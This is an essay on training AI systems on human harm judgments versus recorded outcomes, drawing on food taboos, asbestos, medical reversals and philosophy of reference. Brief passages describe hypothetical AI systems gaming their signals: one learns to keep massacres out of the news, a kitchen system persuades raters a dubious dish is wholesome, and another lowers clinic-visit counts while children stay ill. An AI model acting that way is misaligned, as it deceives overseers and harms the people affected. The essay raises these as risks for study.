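# Human judgments and realized consequences as training signals for concepts such as harm

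## Judged harm, actual harm and two ways to train on them

A machine learning system can learn a concept such as "harmful" from people's judgments about which things are harmful, or from records of what happened to those who ate, touched or used them. The two usually match. For example, people call arsenic a poison, and swallowing it can kill. They differ when people hold false beliefs about what hurts them, and food provides clear examples of both harmful things believed to be safe and safe things believed to be harmful.

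Many people in Madagascar observe *fady*, prohibitions that they believe supernatural powers enforce and that can differ between villages and families. One family may consider goat meat fady and expect misfortune for any member who eats it, while their neighbors eat goat without harm. Relatives might punish someone who broke the ban, but the relatives would be causing that harm, not the meat.

The opposite mistake happened in farming villages along the tributaries of the Danube, where for decades people ate bread that slowly destroyed the kidneys of some of them. Seeds from birthwort, a weed in the local wheat fields, mix with the grain at harvest. They contain aristolochic acid, which damages the kidneys and causes cancers of the upper urinary tract. Stiborová, Arlt and Schmeiser (2016), in *Balkan endemic nephropathy*, estimate that about 100,000 people are at risk and about 25,000 have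 the disease. It begins without symptoms and usually shows itself between the ages of 40 and 60. Only 3 to 7 percent of residents have it, so most people who ate the bread had no reason to suspect it. Researchers suspected heavy metals, mold toxins and chemicals leaching from coal deposits. In the 1960s, one of them, Ivić, fed rabbits flour containing birthwort seeds and saw kidney damage resembling that of the villagers. Other scientists neglected his result until 1993, when doctors described a similar disease in Belgian women who had taken slimming pills contaminated with the same acid. Au, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Honey and Environmental Samples from BEN Endemic Villages in Serbia*, accept the link to bread and add contaminated air as a likely further route of exposure.

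### What the terms mean

"Harmful", "toxic" and "unsafe" are harm-type concepts, which group things by how they affect someone's interests. Interests are whatever makes a life go better or worse for the one who lives it, such as health, freedom from pain and the success of important aims. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Feinberg says that a person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. He separates welfare interests, such as health and enough money to live on, from ulterior interests, which are long-range goals such as writing a book or raising a family. Health counts as an interest even for someone who does not want it, but a strong wish does not create an interest by itself. For example, football fans who have placed no bet may long for their team to win, but most of them lose only their good mood if it loses.

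Actual harm is what leaves someone's interests worse off than they would otherwise have been, whether or not anyone notices. This definition follows the counterfactual comparative account in philosophy. In the version Hanna (2015) defends in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than they are as a result of the event. The closest possible world is the one where as little else as possible is different. The harm doesn't have to be anyone's fault. Feinberg reserves "harm" in the usual legal sense for what people do to one another or to themselves, but he grants that a plague causes enormous harm in the ordinary sense, which is the sense that fits a weed in a wheat field.

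The comparison also doesn't require victims to know they were harmed. Feinberg imagines a man in the prime of life who is shot in the back of the head by an unseen assailant. The man dies at once, never knowing he was in danger, but the killer has still violated his interest in staying alive. The Danube villagers were also harmed without knowing it, but over decades.

Philosophers dispute whether harm can be defined by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Adam Wingårdh, in a paper announced in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), objects that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that he would not have been. For example, a villager who skipped the bread might have eaten porridge or gone hungry. For practical purposes, naming the comparison in advance avoids much of this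 problem. Bread from contaminated flour leaves her worse off than the same bread from clean flour, which is the comparison a doctor would make.

Judged harm is what people say is harmful given what they believe at the time, so it changes when their beliefs change. For example, people began to judge bread made with birthwort seeds harmful when they accepted the evidence against it, although its effect on kidneys had not changed.

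To train a system on judged harm or actual harm, a developer needs data that stand in for it. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as the word "harmful" beside "goat meat". Judgment supervision is training on labels, ratings or comparisons that people give. A widely used form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard sequence. Developers first collect comparisons, in which a judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts human ratings. They then train the main model using those predictions as the reward, and it gradually shifts toward outputs that score well.

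The people who give such ratings often have to say whether an answer is harmless. Liang and colleagues point out that harmlessness often depends on what the user does after reading the answer and on what follows, in which case it is not a property of the text. A rater who approves a recipe after reading it is predicting how the dish will affect the people who eat it.

Outcome supervision is training on recorded measures of what happened afterwards, rather than on forecasts. The recorded quantity, which might be illness, pain or cost, is called the outcome measure. It stands in for the effect on interests, so, like a label, it is not the same thing as actual harm. For the Danube bread, kidney function late in life would be a sensible outcome measure. Stomach aches on the day of the meal would also be an outcome measure, but a nearly useless one.

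People can supply both kinds of supervision. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want future systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they would still allow human feedback if it is grounded in consequences, such as how a cake tastes. Someone who eats the cake and calls it too sweet is reporting its effect on her, which can serve as an outcome measure, whereas a prediction from the recipe that the cake will be too sweet is a judgment.

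### Where the two signals disagree

Any food falls into one of four cases, depending on whether people judge it harmful and whether it is.

| | Actually harmful | Not actually harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged harmful** | Recognized harm (arsenic) | False alarm (goat meat under a fady) |
| **Not judged harmful** | Unrecognized harm (birthwort bread, before anyone suspected it) | Recognized safety (bread from clean flour) |

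Perfect records of judgments and of effects would differ only in the cells for false alarms and unrecognized harms. A developer who tests a system only on cases like arsenic and clean bread, where the records agree, therefore cannot find out which of the two targets it has learned, however many such cases the test includes.

An invented village lets us count the disagreements between judged and actual harm. Its people know 100 foods, and 10 of these are toxic, meaning that a villager who eats one regularly ends up in worse health than if she had eaten a safe food instead. Each food is classed as toxic or safe as the village normally prepares it, because preparation matters for real foods. *Famine Foods*, a review of what people eat in times of hunger, reports that bitter cassava can release lethal cyanide when the cook processes it badly.

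The villagers judge 12 foods harmful. Seven of these are toxic, and the other five are false alarms. The villagers also eat three toxic foods without suspicion. The remaining 85 foods are safe, and everyone believes they are.

Suppose a developer asks the villagers to label all 100 foods and trains a learner that reproduces their labels perfectly. Measured against what the foods do to people, the learner makes eight errors. It misses three of the ten toxic foods, and five of the twelve foods it bans are safe. Its accuracy is 92 percent, but a learner that called every food safe would reach 90 percent.

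The same learner scores 100 percent against the labels, because its answers match the villagers' answers, including on the eight foods in question. Holding back 20 foods for a separate test, as developers commonly do, would not help, because the same villagers would label those foods according to the same beliefs.

The labels can even put two learners in the wrong order. Imagine a rival that knows exactly which foods are toxic. It would disagree with the villagers about eight foods and score 92 percent against their labels, losing a point each time it was right about toxicity and they were not. A developer who had nothing but the labels would choose the learner that copies the villagers. (A learner trained on the village's illness records would have a score of its own, which depends on what the records contain.)

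These results count as errors only if the developer's target is actual harm. If the target is what the villagers call harmful, the copying learner has made no mistakes and the rival has made eight.

### Describing usage and acting on the concept

Some systems only need to describe people's judgments, including the mistaken ones. An ethnographer compiling the village's food rules would include the five false alarms and leave out the three unrecognized toxins, because her list should match what villagers regard as forbidden. A program that predicts which dishes will offend guests also needs to reflect the guests' judgments, whether or not they are correct.

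If the same learner decided which foods a school kitchen could serve, children would eat the three toxic foods it calls safe and never get the five safe foods it rejects. Leaving out a safe food can also do damage. Hanna argues that keeping a benefit from someone can harm them, as when a thief steals medicine that a patient needs to survive. Which errors are worse depends on the food and the circumstances. Banning one safe vegetable may make the children's meals less varied in a good year, but could cause deaths in a famine. A total of eight errors weights them all equally, which is fine for describing the learner's mistakes but can be badly misleading when deciding what the kitchen should serve.

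A system that acts also chooses among options, and its choices can concentrate errors that were rare among those options. Three of the 88 foods that the villagers do not condemn are toxic, so if the kitchen picked its dishes at random from the 88, about 3.4 percent would be toxic. But suppose the kitchen picks the ten cheapest foods, and the three toxic ones are among them because they grow easily. Then 30 percent of the menu is toxic, almost nine times the share under random selection, even though the learner's list is as accurate as before.

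Writers on AI alignment treat this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. The essay *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* concludes from this that an approximate version of what people value is almost never good enough to optimize. That seems too strong for the village, where a kitchen that cooked the ten most familiar dishes might never use an ingredient with an unrecognized toxin. The damage from an error depends on whether the quality the system selects for, here cheapness, tends to occur together with the error.

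A system trained on human judgments may optimize for approval itself. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a world a low rank if they see mass graves in it, usually in a picture of a news broadcast, but they don't mark it down for killings that no picture shows them. The AI may learn that people want massacres kept out of the news. That may predict their rankings quite accurately, but a system acting on it would favor worlds where the killing stays hidden over worlds where reporters find the graves.

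The kitchen could drift the same way if it were rewarded for the villagers' approval and could also talk to them. It might then gain by persuading them that a dubious dish is wholesome. Liang and colleagues worry about this kind of influence on raters' forecasts in RLHF. Outcome records have a similar problem, since a kitchen rewarded for a low count of clinic visits would do well if the children fell ill and nobody took them to the clinic.

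## How often judgments of harm are wrong, and in which direction

In the invented village, people misjudged eight foods out of 100. To find out how many foods people misjudge in a real village, researchers would have to record which foods people judge harmful and find out separately what those foods do. Henrich and Henrich (2010, *The evolution of cultural adaptations*) did much of this in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where women keep food taboos during pregnancy and breastfeeding.

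### Fijian taboos on toxic fish

The islanders get most of their protein from reef fish, some of which cause ciguatera poisoning. A microscopic organism makes the toxins, which build up along the food chain, so large predatory fish tend to carry the most. Victims may have diarrhea, aching joints and burning skin for weeks. The toxins can also harm a fetus and pass to an infant through breast milk. Only a laboratory test can detect the toxins in a fish. Of 60 randomly chosen adults, 58 percent remembered being poisoned at least once.

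The researchers asked the women which foods on a list of 17 were taboo. Moray eel, barracuda and rock cod rank among the most toxic sea animals in the scientific literature, and shark and sea turtle are moderately toxic. Over 87 percent of the women called these species taboo in pregnancy. No other food on the list reached 40 percent, and fewer than 5 percent of women named staples such as yams and cassava. Most women also named red snapper, a highly toxic fish that the researchers had left off the list.

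To see whether the taboos protect anyone, the researchers asked 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and about every fish poisoning they could remember.

| Period of a woman's life | Poisonings per year | Compared with the rest of adulthood |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.043 | 39 percent lower |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31 percent lower |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61 percent lower |
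| Rest of adulthood | 0.070 | |

The last 28 weeks of pregnancy are the fairer test, because many women find the smell of fish disgusting in the first three months and avoid all fish. On average, the women had spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos account for the whole difference in rates, they prevent roughly one poisoning for every four women.

The taboos may not fully account for the lower rates of fish poisoning during pregnancy and breastfeeding. The rates depend on women's memories of past illnesses. Almost every woman kept the taboos, so the researchers had no comparison group of taboo-breakers and instead compared the same women at different times of life. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that other things about pregnancy and breastfeeding might lower the rates. They reply that breastfeeding women need more food and report craving fish, which should expose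 them to more poisoning. This makes the taboos a likely but unproven cause. Women also keep the taboos mainly for their babies' sake, but the researchers counted poisonings of mothers and did not measure the babies' health.

Most moray eels and barracuda carry too little toxin to make anyone ill, and villagers who are not pregnant or breastfeeding eat them regularly. A woman can therefore be right that moray eel is a risky kind of food even though most of the eels she refuses would have been harmless. Anyone counting errors has to decide whether to count kinds of food or individual meals.

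The reasons women gave for the taboos were much less reliable than the taboos themselves. In *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich report what women expected to happen to the baby if a mother ate a forbidden animal. Answers included rough skin from shark and smelly joints from moray eel, but many women said they did not know, and some said nothing would happen. The villagers do not class shark and turtle as poisonous fish. But a mother who gives up moray eel to spare her child smelly joints still avoids the toxin, so her judgment that the eel is harmful can be right even though her reason is false. A developer who discarded every label with a bad explanation would lose some of the most useful warnings.

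Only 4 percent of the women mentioned learning a taboo from direct experience, while 77 percent had learned from their mothers and 61 percent from their grandmothers. For most of the forbidden species, the researchers found no report of a mother having eaten one. Henrich and Henrich think the taboos spread because people copy older women they consider knowledgeable and successful. If women who avoid toxic fish tend to raise healthier families, others will copy them more often, and over generations the avoidance can become common without anyone knowing why it helps. The interviews support the claim about whom women learn from, but nobody observed the taboos spreading, so the rest is an inference from the match between the taboos and the toxins.

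Fewer women avoided foods outside the toxic five. During pregnancy, 37 percent avoided octopus, 20 percent porcupine fish, 19 percent freshwater eel and about a fifth the meat of land animals, nearly always meaning pork. Freshwater eels are not toxic, and Henrich and Henrich suspect that some women extend the moray taboo to them because the two animals seem alike. They expected this mostly among women who had been taught unclearly about taboos in general. Women who avoided freshwater eel did agree with the majority less often about the other foods, 87 percent of the time compared with 93 percent for the other women. Avoiding porcupine fish is less clearly a mistake, since parts of it are extremely toxic unless the cook knows how to prepare it.

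Henrich and Henrich also expect people to adopt food bans too readily, because eating a poison usually does more harm than missing one food among many. If so, false alarms about food should be common, though they do little harm when the eater doesn't need the food she gives up.

### Taboos on nutritious food

In Ethiopia, some pregnant women give up foods they need. Tsegaye, Tamiru and Belachew (2021), in *Food-related taboos and misconceptions during pregnancy among rural communities*, interviewed villagers in the southwest who said that pregnant women should avoid milk, eggs, bananas, avocados and cabbage. Many believed that milk or bananas would stick to the baby's head, or that milk and eggs would make the baby too big to deliver easily. One woman said that women laugh at a mother whose baby is born covered in a white substance. Newborns often have a white coating called vernix, a waxy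 layer that forms naturally on the skin before birth, and the villagers wrongly attributed it to what the mother ate.

These bans may damage women's health. In *Food taboo among pregnant Ethiopian women* (2019), Mohammed, Taye and colleagues compared 187 pregnant women in Addis Ababa who had anemia, a shortage of the blood protein that carries oxygen, with 405 who did not. They did not count avoiding liver or raw meat as a taboo, because eating either may be unsafe in pregnancy. Of the women with anemia, 26.2 percent avoided at least one food because of a taboo, compared with 14.6 percent of the others. After adjustment for education, income and several other factors, the odds of anemia were 2.12 times as high among women who kept a taboo (95 percent confidence interval 1.32 to 3.42). Organ meat and dark leafy greens, both sources of iron, were among the foods these women most often avoided.

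The comparison cannot show that the taboos caused the anemia. The researchers recorded diet and anemia at about the same time, relied on women's own reports of what they avoided, and may have missed differences in poverty that affect both. They also found no significant link between taking iron supplements and anemia, which leaves some doubt about whether a lack of iron connects the taboos to anemia. Still, unlike the Fijian taboos, these lead women to take a nutritional risk for little apparent benefit by giving up greens and meat during pregnancy.

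Estimates of how many pregnant women in Ethiopia keep food taboos vary widely. Debela, Sisay and colleagues (2023), in *Food taboo practices and associated factors among pregnant women in Ethiopia*, combined 16 studies covering 6,730 women and estimated that 34.22 percent kept a food taboo. Individual results ranged from 12 percent in Mekelle to 67.4 percent in Gursum district. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of some results to reach print more easily than others, lowered the estimate to 21.31 percent. Tofik, Gobena and colleagues (2025), in *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024*, found a rate of 56 percent among 418 women.

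These percentages give the share of women who avoid at least one food, not the share of judgments that are wrong. A woman who wrongly avoids bananas but is right about 50 other foods counts the same as one who is wrong about ten foods. The surveys also don't measure whether each taboo causes harm.

Studies from other countries have the same gap. *Food taboos during pregnancy* (Maggiulli et al., 2022) analyzes 32 articles on pregnancy taboos in farming and non-farming societies. Farming societies more often justified a taboo by the fear of a large baby and a difficult birth. Maggiulli et al. connect this fear to obstructed labor, in which the baby cannot pass through the birth canal. Obstructed labor remains a major threat to mothers' lives in Africa and Asia. People can therefore recognize a real danger but give up the wrong foods to avoid it, although the analysis compares foods and reasons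 and does not measure whether avoiding a food made births safer. It also leaves out taboos for which the original article gave no reason, so it would miss a useful rule that people follow without knowing why.

### Asbestos and the delay in recognizing harm

Studies of taboos start from what people avoid, so they miss dangers that nobody suspects. People recognize those dangers only after the harm has occurred, sometimes long after. Large-scale production of asbestos, a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral, began when mines opened in Quebec in the late 1870s. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, warned that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Her warning had little effect. In 1930 two other British inspectors, Merewether and Price, reported lung scarring in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined, and Britain introduced dust controls the next year.

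By then doctors accepted that heavy exposure could scar the lungs, but they had not established that asbestos caused cancer. Richard Doll's *Mortality from Lung Cancer in Asbestos Workers* (1955) followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in dusty parts of a factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national death rates. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 cases of a rare cancer of the lung lining in South Africa. Some patients had never worked with asbestos but had lived near the mines. Most specialists accepted the link to cancer during the 1960s, yet Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos in general use until 1999, a century after Deane's warning.

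People stopped being wrong about different harms of asbestos at different times. Someone in 1935 who said that asbestos scarred workers' lungs but that living near a mine was safe would have been right about the first claim and wrong about the second. The cancers asbestos causes usually appear decades after the first exposure, which delayed recognition and would also delay any outcome record meant to correct people's judgments.

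### Mistakes by experts

Even doctors with access to good research have mistaken a safe food for a harmful one. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergy should not eat peanuts until the age of three. It was concerned that eating peanuts too early, while the immune system was immature, might cause an allergy to them. The academy withdrew the advice in 2008 because it found no good evidence that waiting helped.

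*Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) showed that delaying peanut could do harm. The trial, known as LEAP, enrolled 640 infants between four and eleven months old who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. The researchers randomly assigned them to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it until age five. Among children whose skin had not reacted to peanut at the start, 13.7 percent of those who avoided it were allergic at five, compared with 1.9 percent of those who ate it. Among children whose skin had reacted mildly, the figures were 35.3 and 10.6 percent.

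The old advice to keep peanuts away from infants was a false alarm that probably caused some of the allergies it was meant to prevent. Even a large survey of pediatricians in 2000 would not have exposed the mistake if most had relied on the same guidance. But the trial of early peanut feeding does not show that peanuts are safe for every infant, because the researchers left out those with strong skin reactions at the start, some of whom were probably already allergic.

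Studies comparing peanut allergy rates before and after the advice changed found smaller differences than the trial did. *Association Between Earlier Introduction of Peanut and Prevalence of Peanut Allergy in Infants in Australia* (Soriano, Peters and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of infants who ate peanut before their first birthday had risen from 21.6 to 85.6 percent. After adjustment for changes in the population, peanut allergy fell from 3.1 to 2.6 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (Gabryszewski, Dudley and colleagues, 2025) found a proportionally larger fall in the records of American pediatric practices, where diagnosed peanut allergy among young children went from 0.79 to 0.45 percent. Smaller effects are not surprising, because most infants in the general population are at lower risk than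 those in the trial, and parents may not keep feeding peanut as regularly as the trial required. Other changes over the same years could also have raised or lowered the rates.

Peanut advice is one case, and medicine has many others. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) examined more than 3,000 trials for *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*. They counted a reversal when a trial found that an established practice was no better than an older or less intensive one. Many of those trials tested new treatments and could not have produced a reversal, so the ratio of reversals to trials, about 13 percent, does not measure how often doctors are wrong.

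An earlier review, *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), has a more useful denominator, the 363 articles in one leading journal that tested an existing practice. Of these, 146 (about 40 percent) contradicted the practice, 138 (38 percent) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive. The 40 percent figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers rarely run expensive trials of practices like setting a broken leg and are more likely to test those that someone already doubts.

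Some of the reversed practices merely failed to help, though patients still bore their costs and side effects. Others were harmful. The NICE-SUGAR trial (2009) tested strict control of blood sugar in intensive care, which many hospitals had adopted because they expected it to save lives. Within 90 days, 27.5 percent of patients under strict control had died, compared with 24.9 percent of those under looser control. Doctors had failed to recognize this harm, while those who warned against peanuts had made the opposite error of seeing a harm that was not there.

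In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner examined the common complaint that regulators raise too many false alarms. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged only four to be clear examples, including the American response to a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976 and the warnings about the sweetener saccharin. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the question.

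Hansen and Tickner's findings are good evidence that critics call alarms false too quickly. The findings are weaker evidence that false alarms are rare, because Hansen and Tickner did not start from a list of all warnings regulators had issued. They also required fairly firm evidence of safety before calling an alarm false, so they did not count an unresolved case as a mistake, even though it may later prove to be one.

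### Why these studies give no general error rate

In the invented village, the measured error rate depends heavily on which foods a researcher tests, even though the people and their beliefs are the same. Testing only the 12 foods the villagers judge harmful would give an error rate of 42 percent, because five of those foods are safe. Testing only the foods they accept would give 3.4 percent, and testing all 100 would give 8 percent.

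The real studies also chose their cases unevenly. Henrich and Henrich deliberately put toxic species on their checklist, so the women's excellent record on those 17 foods can't be assumed to hold for everything they eat, let alone for their views on medicine or machinery. The Ethiopian surveys were designed to find taboos. The reviews of medical reversals cover only practices that researchers thought worth testing, and Hansen and Tickner began with warnings that someone had already attacked. Asbestos became a famous example because people had been so wrong about it for so long. These figures count different things (foods, women, treatments and warnings), so their average would not be a meaningful error rate.

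The direction of error is just as hard to generalize. Henrich and Henrich give a reason to expect too many bans on food, but it applies only when people give up little by obeying the ban. An asbestos manufacturer stood to lose a great deal from a ban, and so had a strong reason to doubt the warnings. Counts of known mistakes are also likely to understate missed harms, since nobody can count a missed harm until someone recognizes it. False alarms can go unnoticed too, particularly when everyone avoids the food and nobody learns that it was safe.

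To estimate the error rate for a particular system, a developer could draw a random sample of the cases it will handle and have someone establish the effects of each without consulting the labels. For food, that might mean laboratory tests for toxins. The tests would detect ciguatera toxin in a barracuda, but they would have missed the poison in the Danube villages' bread before scientists suspected birthwort, because nobody knew what to test for.

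## Whether "harmful" refers to people's judgments or to damage to their interests

Counting people's mistakes about harm makes sense only if they can be mistaken about it. Hardly anyone uses "harmful" to mean "what people here consider harmful". If the word meant that, the Danube villagers who thought their bread was safe would have been right, and the bread would have become harmful when they changed their minds.

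The words "harmful" and "banned" work differently. Asbestos was still in general use in Britain in 1950. People say that it was harmful then, even to workers who thought it safe, but nobody would say that it had been banned then without people realizing.

### The argument from retraction

The difference between "banned" and "harmful" supports an argument that "harmful" refers to actual harm:

1. People use the word "harmful" to help themselves and others avoid damage.
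2. When they learn that something they called harmful does no damage, or that something they called safe does, they withdraw the earlier judgment as mistaken.
3. If their judgment had decided whether the thing was harmful, they would have had no mistake to withdraw.
4. So a judgment of harm is evidence about what is harmful and does not make it so.

The history of peanut advice fits the argument. Doctors who now recommend peanut in the first year of life believe that the old advice against it was wrong, not that early peanut was dangerous in 2000 and has since become safe.

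Judgments can still be very good evidence. The fish that are taboo for Fijian women closely match the fish that are toxic, so a cook on Yasawa Island should take the taboos seriously. But she would have a reason to ignore a taboo if laboratory tests showed that the fish it forbids was safe.

### How people can refer to a harm they know nothing about

Villagers could use a word for damage without knowing which of their foods caused it. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam explained how this is possible for words such as "water". He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is not H2O. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a complicated formula that he abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart, and a man on Earth could have had the same thoughts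 about "water" as his double on Twin Earth. Putnam argues that the man was nevertheless talking about H2O and his double about XYZ. If the man had called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been mistaken, although nobody could have shown this for about another fifty years.

On this account, people fix what "water" refers to by pointing at samples. The word covers whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff speakers have called water, and finding out which liquids are the same may take a lot of science. Speakers also rely on one another. Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech, but he still means elms when he says "elm", because other people can tell the trees apart.

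"Toxic" works similarly. A parent who asks whether a berry is toxic wants to know what it would do to her child, and she will usually trust a toxicologist over the neighbors. The Danube villagers had no expert who knew the bread was toxic, so they were like people who talked about water before chemistry.

Putnam's account requires most of the samples to be of the same kind. In the invented village, seven of the twelve foods that people judged harmful were toxic, so their word could plausibly refer to toxicity. If only one had been toxic, it would be less clear that the villagers were talking about toxicity and had made eleven mistakes. They might have been talking about something else, such as what their elders forbid.

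Harmful things, unlike samples of water, have no common ingredient. Arsenic, asbestos and a badly built staircase are alike only in what they do to people. Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) gives an account of reference that can cover such words. Roughly, a term refers to a property if certain causes tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. These causes include ways of recognizing clear cases, the teaching of mostly true beliefs and a habit of deferring to experts.

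One of Boyd's examples is "healthy". He treats health as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some promote the others or because underlying processes maintain them. Medical research can settle some disputes about who is healthier, sometimes against people's first impressions. Other cases are vague, and Boyd thinks no further facts would settle them. He extends the account to moral goodness, which he understands as a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as medical care, friendship and control over one's own life. He thinks that finding out which needs people have is a difficult empirical problem. Paul Bloomfield argues in *Of Goodness and Healthiness* that moral goodness is as real as physical health and that people can know about both in the same way.

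If Boyd is right, the history of a word is evidence about what it refers to. Beliefs about asbestos moved toward the truth as inspectors and doctors collected evidence, although this took most of a century. This is expected if actual harm influences how people use "harmful". Boyd's account requires only a tendency toward the truth, so it allows for long periods of error.

### What a person points to with a label

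Writers on AI alignment similarly distinguish between a label and what the labeler has in mind. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people training an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of a camera, and another presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. She would also press it for a convincing plastic strawberry, and she might press it by accident for a scarf if she slipped. To predict her labels perfectly, a learner would have to count both as strawberries. The concept that best fits the labels is therefore "whatever makes her press the button" rather than "strawberry", the concept the trainers intended.

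The example assumes that the trainers want a real strawberry, so it cannot prove that people who say "harmful" mean actual damage. But people's willingness to retract their labels is evidence that they do. The woman at the button would withdraw her label if she bit into the strawberry and found it was plastic, and a villager would withdraw "safe" if she learned that the bread was damaging her kidneys.

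Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* gives another reason to think that "harmful" refers to damage to people's interests. He observes that people care about the actual state of the world and not just their own estimate of it, and that they can even care about the happiness of people they will never meet. A mother in a Danube village wanted her children to be healthy, and falsely believing that they were would not have given her what she wanted.

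Wentworth also sees a difficulty, because people mostly care about things they infer rather than observe directly, which he calls latent variables, and some of these may not exist. He asks, for example, what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A family might likewise avoid goat because it believes the meal would hurt its dead ancestors. A doctor can examine a child's kidneys, but if there are no ancestral spirits, there is nothing to examine that would show whether the family is right.

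In a reply below the essay, Abram Demski argues that nobody should impose a solution to such cases from outside. People have often had to rethink their values after discovering that something they cared about did not exist, and he wants an AI to learn which ways of rethinking them people would approve of. The family might drop the ban, or it might keep avoiding goat to honor the dead. That could be a sensible reason to keep the ban, but the family would no longer be claiming that eating goat harms anyone.

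### Doubts about how people use the word

People sometimes call things harmful for reasons other than preventing damage. A parent may tell her son that a cake is poisonous because she wants to save it for a guest. But her lie depends on the ordinary meaning of "poisonous", since he leaves the cake alone only because he thinks poison would hurt him.

Translation can cause a more serious problem, because a researcher might translate a villager's word as "harmful" when it means something closer to "forbidden". *Fady* is a word for a prohibition, and a food may count as fady just because a family accepts a ban on it. Labels that use such a word describe rules, so the family would have no reason to withdraw them after learning that goat is nourishing. A developer could find out which meaning people have in mind by asking them whether the word would still apply if the food never hurt anyone in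 any way.

Some people still judge something harmful after seeing good evidence that it isn't. An Ethiopian villager who believes that milk makes babies too big might not trust a nurse who says otherwise. If he replies that the nurse has not seen the difficult births in his village, he is still arguing about damage. But a defender of the argument from retraction can't dismiss every refusal to retract as stubbornness, because then nothing people did could count against the argument. If villagers agreed that milk does nothing bad to mothers or babies and still called it harmful in the same sense, that would be good evidence that they meant something other than damage.

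The argument from retraction rules out only the view that people's present judgments decide what is harmful. People would also retract their mistakes if "harmful" meant "what we would judge harmful if we knew all the facts", and on that view judgments would still decide what is harmful.

### Concepts that depend on people's responses

Some concepts depend on how people respond to things, and philosophers call them response-dependent. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) gives the example of sweetness. When Railton says he finds sugar sweet, he means it causes a certain taste sensation in him under ordinary circumstances. If sugar stopped causing that sensation in anyone, a chemist could not insist that it still tasted sweet.

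Harm can't depend on people's responses under ordinary circumstances, because the Danube villagers ate contaminated bread under such circumstances and noticed nothing wrong for decades. If harm depends on responses at all, it would have to depend on those of people who knew much more than the villagers did.

Leo Gao, in *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023), explains why it is risky to define a concept by what people would say after learning more. A good enough fake tree can fool people, but they can improve their understanding, for example by studying a biology textbook. One might define an actual tree as whatever they would call a tree at the end of this process. Gao points out that the process might never settle on an answer, might settle on a wrong one, or might take an extremely long time. He concludes that the concept of what is "actually" a tree may not be well defined.

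That problem arises for harm only if the end of inquiry determines what is harmful. The counterfactual definition of actual harm doesn't make harm depend on the end of inquiry, so the Danube bread would have been harmful even if scientists had blamed coal forever. Railton likewise requires a real property to have its features whether or not anyone believes in it, or even has good reason to. He also requires that people can interact with it and that it can influence what they think and do. Kidney disease met that condition when it led doctors to look for a cause.

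Gao's worry is harder to answer when people agree on an effect but disagree about whether it is bad for someone. Careful reflection may help determine whether it is, but may not lead everyone to the same conclusion.

### Moral Twin Earth

In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), Horgan and Timmons use disagreements about values to attack Boyd's account. Their best-known thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, adapts Putnam's. People there use "good" and "right" as people on Earth do, to decide how to act and to judge one another. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (Pekka Väyrynen, 2018) describes a version in which people on Earth call actions good if they maximize overall happiness, while the twins call them good if one could will that everyone act that way.

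If "good" works like "water", the two peoples are talking about different properties, so a visitor from Earth who says it is good to kill one innocent person to save many would not contradict a twin who says it isn't. But they do seem to disagree. People who used "water" for H2O and for XYZ could clear up the confusion by adopting two words, whereas the visitor and the twin would still have to argue about whether to kill.

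Horgan and Timmons call a theory of meaning chauvinistic if it ties a word too closely to one group's use of it and so rules out real disagreements. They think humans may disagree as deeply as the inhabitants of the two planets. Putnam described a dispute with a colleague, whom Horgan and Timmons identify as Robert Nozick, about whether governments may spend money on welfare. Both men had thought hard about the question, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that further reflection would have led Putnam and Nozick to agree.

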